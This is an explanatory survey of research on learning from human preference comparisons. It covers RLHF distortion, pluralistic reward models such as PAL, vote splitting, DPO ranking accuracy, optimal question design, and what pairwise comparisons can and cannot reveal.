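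However, ordinary comparisons don't reveal average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility is lost as a result. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with a rationality parameter β.

Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The minority almost always picks A, but the majority picks B only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. The votes split almost evenly, so the fit gives the answers nearly equal scores, even though A has an average utility of 0.20 and B only 0.08.

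Gölz and colleagues call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average and the average a method delivers its "distortion". When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. RLHF does worse than this, though if the model can drift freely from its starting point, its distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4.

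With a limit on drift, the worst case grows exponentially with β. For example, suppose 97% of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 3% value B at 1 and the others at 0. C is the best answer, but the starting model almost never writes it and the limit on drift keeps it rare, so the choice is between A and B. If nearly all the comparisons are against C, B wins 3.6% of them and A wins 3.2%, because the few people who love B make up for everyone else's indifference. The fit therefore gives B the higher reward, although A's average utility is more than six times as high. The same applies to DPO in the paper's setup.

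Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by not fitting a reward. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion for any limit on drift and any choice of pairs to compare. Without a limit on drift, it matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports simulations in which RLHF chose the majority's favorite of two options but switched to the other when a third was added, while maximal lotteries stayed with the favorite.

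These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires the comparison data to differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Even the best guarantee is weak, since a distortion of 2.5 means people might get, on average, only 40% of the satisfaction they could have had.

### Giving people different answers

*Modeling the Plurality of Human Preferences via Ideal Points*, a workshop paper, avoids choosing one winner for everyone. It presents PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, which learns a separate reward for each person. PAL builds on a model that the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Answers are points in a space, each person has an ideal point in the same space, and people prefer the answers nearest to it:

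P(person i chooses A over B) = h(distance from B to i's ideal² − distance from A to i's ideal²)

Here h is any increasing function that gives 50% when the distances are equal, such as the logistic function. Suppose the short answer is at 1 on a line and the long one at 2. With the logistic function, someone whose ideal is 1.2 chooses the short answer 65% of the time, and someone whose ideal is 2 chooses it 27% of the time.

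PAL also has to learn the space. It trains a small network to transform an existing language or image model's representations of the answers until distances match people's choices. Learning every ideal point separately would require a lot of data from each person, so PAL treats each point as a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. With prototypes at 1 and 2, someone at 1.2 has weights of 80% and 20%. For a new person, PAL keeps the space and the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the request, so the same person can want a short answer to one question and a long one to another.

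The longer preprint, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), tests the method on three main datasets. Accuracy is the share of new choices the method predicts correctly.

| Dataset | Source of the choices | PAL's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five | 61.7% for a personalized method using a 6-billion-parameter model |
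| Pick-a-Pic | Users comparing generated images | 71.1% | 71.9% for PickScore, a reward model with about a billion parameters |
| Persona | Simulated people with different interests, such as art or mathematics | Close to 100% with enough prototypes and data | Lower with too few prototypes |

On a later set of images that PickScore had not seen in training, PAL scored 70.0% to PickScore's 68.0%, with PAL using only about 6 million trained parameters. But the results on real choices are weak evidence that modeling disagreement helps. On the summaries, going from one prototype to five added less than half a percentage point.

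Chen and colleagues blame the datasets, which contain too little disagreement for a method that models it to show much benefit. Annotators often work from strict rubrics, so their choices reflect the rubric's criteria rather than their own tastes. The team behind the summary data also kept only annotators who agreed with the researchers often enough. In Pick-a-Pic's training set, 12,487 image pairs have labels from different users, who disagreed on only 701 of them. In the test set, users disagreed on none of the shared pairs.

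PAL did much better when the researchers added disagreement themselves. They tinted some of the images so that one simulated group preferred red tones and the other blue. PAL then reached 95.2%, against 75.4% for a single reward model. A revised version of the paper, *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used summaries, with a simulated majority that preferred longer ones and a minority that preferred shorter ones. PAL predicted 91.6% of new people's choices after seeing ten comparisons from each, while ordinary DPO predicted 55.4%. The researchers' explanation for the weak results on real data is plausible, but these simulated groups differ in one obvious respect, and real disagreements are probably harder to learn.

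In the opening example, PAL could give short answers to the 60% and long ones to the 40%. To do this, a developer has to record who made each comparison and collect some comparisons from every new user. PAL also cannot represent people outside the range of its prototypes, such as someone whose ideal is 3 when the prototypes are at 1 and 2. Adding prototypes can reduce accuracy when there is little data per person. A system that learns individual preferences will learn that someone likes flattery as readily as it learns that they like short answers.

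Voting rules produce a single policy, so they need less information about each person, but the people who lose the vote have to live with the result. For some decisions this is unavoidable. Helping with a phishing email affects people other than the user, so it would make little sense to let each user decide whether a chatbot should do it. A developer could reasonably personalize length and tone while setting limits on such requests collectively.

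### When similar answers split the vote

Some annotators choose from more than two options. For example, a customer service agent might pick one of several replies suggested by a language model. The Bradley-Terry model, when extended to more than two options, assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are offered.

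Suppose half of people choose A and half choose B, and someone adds an exact copy of B. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), A and B must remain equally likely, and the copy must be as likely as B, so the formula predicts that each gets a third of the choices. But people who prefer A have no reason to switch, so A still gets half, and B and its copy get a quarter each.

Xu and colleagues show how this can reward the wrong answer. In their example, 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another. Annotators choose among three messages, two of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular messages get 30% of the choices each, while the other gets 40%. The fit gives the less popular kind a reward lead of ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. With one message of each kind, it would give the popular kind a lead of about 0.41.

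A better starting model can make this worse because it writes more of the popular messages, which splits their vote further. If 80% of its messages are the popular kind and annotators choose from four messages, the formula implies that any majority smaller than about 66% will lose.

Vote splitting also appeared in a test on real text, which used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, and preferred its own answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of choices correctly. When each query instead contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50% and the reward model tended to favor GPT-3.5. Vote splitting would produce this result, because the three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while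 the single GPT-3.5 answer gets about 30%. The test used only one question and simulated annotators, but vote splitting doesn't depend on either.

For standard reward fitting and DPO, the failure can occur only when a query has more than two options, and most preference data consists of pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert larger choices into pairs, but the obvious conversion, which counts the chosen message as beating each of the others, would not help in their three-message example. The less popular message would still beat each popular one by 40 to 30. Asking annotators to rank all three would solve this, because 60% would then put both popular messages above the less popular one.

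Duplicate answers can also distort a fit to pairwise comparisons, because the fit ranks answers by their average share of wins. Suppose the short answer beats the long one 60% of the time, the short answer beats a third answer 60% of the time, and the long one beats the third 75% of the time. The short answer ranks first, with an average of 60% against the long one's 57.5%. Adding a copy of the third answer raises the long one's average to 63%, which moves it into first place. Conitzer and colleagues had already recommended that RLHF be robust to such copies, since chatbots often produce very similar responses.

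Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicate answers and propose a weighted version that is. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-duplicates split a share between them, so adding one hardly changes the influence of the other answers. In a test, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the data made the standard fit give its highest reward to art instead of romance, while the weighted fit's rewards stayed roughly the same.

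The weighted version needs a similarity measure that matches what annotators care about. A computer may rate two answers as nearly identical when they differ only by the word "not", even though a reader would not. The proof also assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers many times, but in practice a newly written answer may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers before fitting, and leave open how often near-duplicates cause problems in real data.

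## Do the training methods learn what people prefer, and what should people be asked?

Even when annotators are reliable and agree with one another, the language model still has to learn their preferences. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, a poster at the Vienna workshop, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that after standard training, a model is often still more likely to write an answer that annotators rejected than the one they chose. Their explanation concerns DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons.

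### How DPO works

RLHF trades reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty has weight λ, the model that strikes the best balance writes each answer with a probability proportional to

π_start(answer) × exp(reward / λ)

where π_start is the starting model's probability for that answer. DPO uses this relationship in reverse. If training has made an answer more likely, DPO treats the increase as a measure of the answer's reward:

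reward = λ × log(π(answer) / π_start(answer)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request. It therefore cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the gap between two rewards. For a pair in which annotators chose W over L, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(λ × [log(π(W) / π_start(W)) − log(π(L) / π_start(L))])

where σ is the logistic function. The loss starts at 0.69, because the two models are identical at first, and falls as W becomes more likely relative to L. (Most papers write β for λ, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) DPO is cheaper than RLHF because it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, and still measures everything from the starting model.

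### Does training correct wrong rankings?

Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other one. They measured it for 14 open models on six preference datasets, using up to 1,000 pairs from each. Developers had tuned four of the models on preferences: versions of Llama 2, Gemma, Tulu 2 and Zephyr with about 7 billion parameters each. These four mostly scored below 60%. On Anthropic's helpfulness dataset they scored 46–47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

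Length explains part of this. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each word or word fragment, so long answers get low probabilities, but annotators usually prefer the longer answer. Adjusting for length raised the scores on the Anthropic data to 51–53%. The main exception to the poor results was a synthetic dataset, where three of the four tuned models reached about 95% after the adjustment.

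Perfect training would not always reach 100% either, because the penalty ties the model to its starting point. If a share α of raters prefers W, the ideal result is

π(W) / π(L) = [π_start(W) / π_start(L)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/λ)

The researchers used this formula to calculate an idealized accuracy on a dataset with several human ratings for each pair. They did not know every model's penalty weight, so they tried five values. The table gives the median result.

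| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealized | Length-adjusted accuracy | Idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

These gaps probably overstate how badly the training method fails, since the models may have learned from quite different comparisons. But the researchers also trained three smaller or similar-sized models with DPO and checked their rankings on the training data. In the run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the starting model's wrong rankings by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest.

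The reason is that the DPO loss doesn't fall by any extra amount when training puts a pair in the right order. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −15, and λ is 0.1. If training narrows this gap of 5 by 4, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, but the model still ranks the rejected answer higher and is 2.7 times as likely to write it. If the starting model had ranked the two correctly, widening the gap by 4 would have reduced the loss by the same amount.

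To correct the ranking in this example, training must bring the loss below 0.47. If the initial gap were 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones, which makes sense because differences in log-probability can accumulate over a long answer.

Even the ideal DPO formula sometimes leaves the ranking wrong. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the formula narrows the gap by only about 4. With this penalty and this starting model, a majority of 62% or less is too small to reverse the order.

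### Does a wrong ranking mean a worse answer?

A model that ranks a pair of answers in the wrong order may still give users good answers. RLHF and DPO both penalize departure from the starting model to preserve what it learned before. In the example, the starting model would write the preferred answer about once in 500 million attempts and the other about once in 3 million. Users will almost always see some other answer, and training could improve those answers while leaving this pair in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues say they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

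They also measured win rates for Pythia 2.8B, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, using 500 responses. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. The researchers suspect that pushing the preferred and rejected answers further apart damages the model's general ability to write.

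The title is accurate, but the paper doesn't show that preference training fails. Its stronger finding is that neither a falling loss nor a rising ranking accuracy is a reliable sign that people would like the model's answers better. The researchers suggest starting from better models and collecting new comparisons of the current model's answers.

### Which comparisons are worth collecting?

New comparisons cost money, and some are much more informative than others. In *Optimal Design for Human Feedback*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues consider a developer who has many questions, each with several candidate answers, and can afford only a limited number of judgments. They presented a fuller version, *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), at NeurIPS.

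The method describes each answer by a set of features and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them. Before any judgments are collected, it calculates how often to ask each question so that the largest error in the estimated rewards stays small. Annotators then score or rank the answers to the selected questions. The developer estimates the weights from these judgments and uses them to rank the answers to all the questions, including those nobody judged.

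Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 questions the answers differ only in tone, and in the remaining one only in accuracy. A developer who picks questions at random will learn almost nothing about accuracy. Under the optimal design, the developer asks the accuracy question half of the time.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of two real datasets. On one, it ranked answers as well with 150 judgments as the best competing method did with 500. On the other, it needed 300 judgments to match the best competing method's 1,000. On artificial questions with ranked answers, the competing method needed nearly twice as many judgments. However, all of these judgments were simulated. For the real datasets, the researchers fitted a choice model to the recorded preferences and drew new rankings from it.

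That model is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings and assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The method also assumes that everyone shares the same weights and that the errors in their judgments are independent. This last assumption matters more than usual because the design may repeat the same question hundreds of times. If annotators tend to misjudge the one question about accuracy in the same way, half of the data will contain that mistake.

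*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* chooses questions one at a time, using the answers so far. It treats the search for a good prompt as a dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly tries two options and finds out only which one won. The user first supplies a few examples of the task or a rough prompt, from which a language model generates a pool of candidates. Each round then has four steps:

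1. A small neural network learns to predict a hidden score for every prompt from the comparisons so far.
2. The algorithm picks the prompt with the highest predicted score.
3. It picks a second prompt by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted score. The bonus is larger for prompts that differ from the first one and from those already tried.
4. The user sees the response to each prompt and says which is better.

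At the end, the algorithm recommends the tried prompt with the highest predicted score. On average over 30 tasks, it found better instructions than random search and two other bandit methods. In one task, the model had to name the larger of two animals. At first, the best instruction was to choose the second animal in each pair, which was right 30% of the time. After 120 rounds, the algorithm had found an instruction to choose the larger animal, and accuracy was 100%. The algorithm also did better than the methods it was compared with at finding prompts for an image generator and at choosing among a chatbot's responses.

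Because the method serves a single user, it doesn't have to assume that people agree with each other. It still assumes that this user has stable preferences and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers tested it without real users, simulating choices from test accuracy, similarity to a target image or the output of a reward model. When they made the simulated choices noisier, the method's advantage shrank and eventually disappeared, so its value in practice depends on how consistent real users are, which these experiments can't show.

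### When no hidden score fits the choices

Simulating people with a Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model guarantees that there is a hidden score behind their choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), presented at ICML in Seoul, examines what happens when no such score exists.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if people choose A over B and B over C, each by 2 to 1, they must choose A over C by 4 to 1. If they instead choose C over A by 2 to 1, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair, no set of scores can reproduce these choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model then finds the closest match that scores allow, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the remaining error.

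In this example, a developer who collects equal numbers of all three comparisons will get three equal scores and predict an even split for every pair. A developer who rarely compares A with C will get a clear ranking with A on top, and will predict that people choose A over C nearly 80% of the time, when they actually choose C two times out of three.

This qualifies the work on optimal design. If the choice model is right, selecting questions carefully just makes the estimates more precise, but if the model is wrong, the selection also affects which answer the developer gets.

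To check the theory, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on two artificial datasets, one that fit Bradley-Terry and one altered so that it didn't. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points on the first and 6.6 on the second. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

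They also help developers think about whether Bradley-Terry suits their own data. It fits if, for each request, the preferred and rejected answers come from independent sources, such as one generator of good answers and another of bad ones. Its fit is more doubtful when someone produced the preferred answer by editing the rejected one. The researchers acknowledge that this is difficult to test with real text.

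Their results do support the premise of optimal design, that some comparisons are much more useful than others. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, a developer can't tell whether A is better than C. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset avoids such gaps and call this its connectivity. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general requests like those in UltraFeedback, one of the four. Another reward model supplied the correct answers.

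| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity emphasize safety, and they gave the worst results on general requests. SHP had the highest connectivity but came second, so connectivity alone is not enough to produce the best result. The researchers' explanation is that large reward gaps also help, because a moderate error is less likely to reverse the order of two answers. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from four datasets.

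### What comparisons leave out

Even if a hidden score exists, comparisons may not show how much better one answer is than another. The previous section described this problem for people who disagree, but *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that it also arises when everyone agrees.

They treat a trained model as having a fixed set of strategies for answering requests. Further training teaches it when to use each one, but it can't always predict which will work best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful strategy is worth 0.9 on every problem, while a quick one is worth 1 on the two-thirds of problems that are easy and 0 on the rest. The quick strategy wins two-thirds of the comparisons, but its average value is only 0.67, so the careful one is better. If the quick strategy were worth 0.8 on the hard problems, the comparisons would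 come out the same, but its average would be 0.93 and it would be the better choice. No algorithm can use error-free comparisons, however many it has, to distinguish these two cases.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any starting model and any training algorithm that uses only comparisons, there is some objective on which the trained model falls far short of the best achievable performance. In the worst case, the ratio between the two grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. This assumes that the number of possible requests is much larger than the number of strategies or of distinctions the model can make between requests.

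Noise in people's choices can help because, under the standard Bradley-Terry formula, the size of the reward gap can be inferred from how consistently people choose one answer over another. Earlier researchers had relied on this to show that comparisons can be sufficient. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify the exact relationship between noise and value. They prove that the guarantee fails again under a different version of the model, in which the odds equal the ratio of the two values. The work on unreliable annotators gives another reason for caution, since inconsistent choices don't always mean a weak preference.

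Their case study concerns backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider its earlier reasoning. They took 50 questions, mostly in mathematics and logic, and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. If training generalizes from these choices, it will discourage backtracking, which helps on harder problems. This is plausible, but the experiment used a simulated annotator and did not train a model on its choices. It is also reasonable to prefer the more direct answer when both are correct.

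The theorem limits how far new data could fix the failures that Chen and colleagues found. Comparisons of the current model's own answers might correct some wrong rankings, but they still wouldn't show how much better one answer is than another. The theorem also qualifies the argument in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* for collecting comparisons rather than scores, since a small number of scores can supply that missing information. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that limits the loss to a constant factor, using a number of scores that grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies. They leave open how to get people to give scores that reflect true value.

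### Asking a different question

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to learn how strong a preference is without asking annotators for a number. An annotator sees two pairs of clips showing, for example, a robot's behavior, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better clip in that pair only. The paper began as a workshop poster and later appeared at the main ICML conference.

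Suppose a developer knows that people prefer A to B and B to C, and has to choose between a robot that always does B and one that does A or C with equal probability. The second robot is better on average only if people prefer A to B more strongly than they prefer B to C. Ordinary error-free comparisons can't show whether they do. If the annotator finds A and B easier to tell apart than B and C, that suggests the second robot is better.

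This inference assumes that people find a pair easier to judge when the difference in value is larger. The assumption seems reasonable for a robot that either falls over or stays upright. It is less convincing for text, where a spelling mistake can be easier to spot than a wrong dose of medicine. In that case, the new question would exaggerate the importance of superficial qualities, much as ordinary comparisons do.

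Feng and colleagues report faster learning on standard tasks, with the clearest benefit in classical control problems, where preference strength matters most. The theorem by Zhao and colleagues strengthens the case for collecting information about preference strength, although it doesn't show that ease of judgment is the right way to measure it. In the workshop version, the researchers expected annotators to need less effort.

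People could also explain what they want in words. Martin Urcelay and colleagues use a language model to turn free text into a reward model. They report that it approximated the true reward accurately after very few human interactions. The tasks were reinforcement learning problems, some with few enough situations to list in a table and others with continuous measurements such as position. Text can convey things that a choice between two clips cannot. With a comment like "Good route, but too close to the stairs", a person can praise one quality and say what to change about another.

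The method assumes that people can put their preferences into words and that the language model will interpret them as intended. Both are more likely when people are judging a robot's route than a long medical answer. An annotator who doesn't notice a wrong dose won't mention it, and one who prefers confident prose may sincerely say they chose an answer because it was more accurate.
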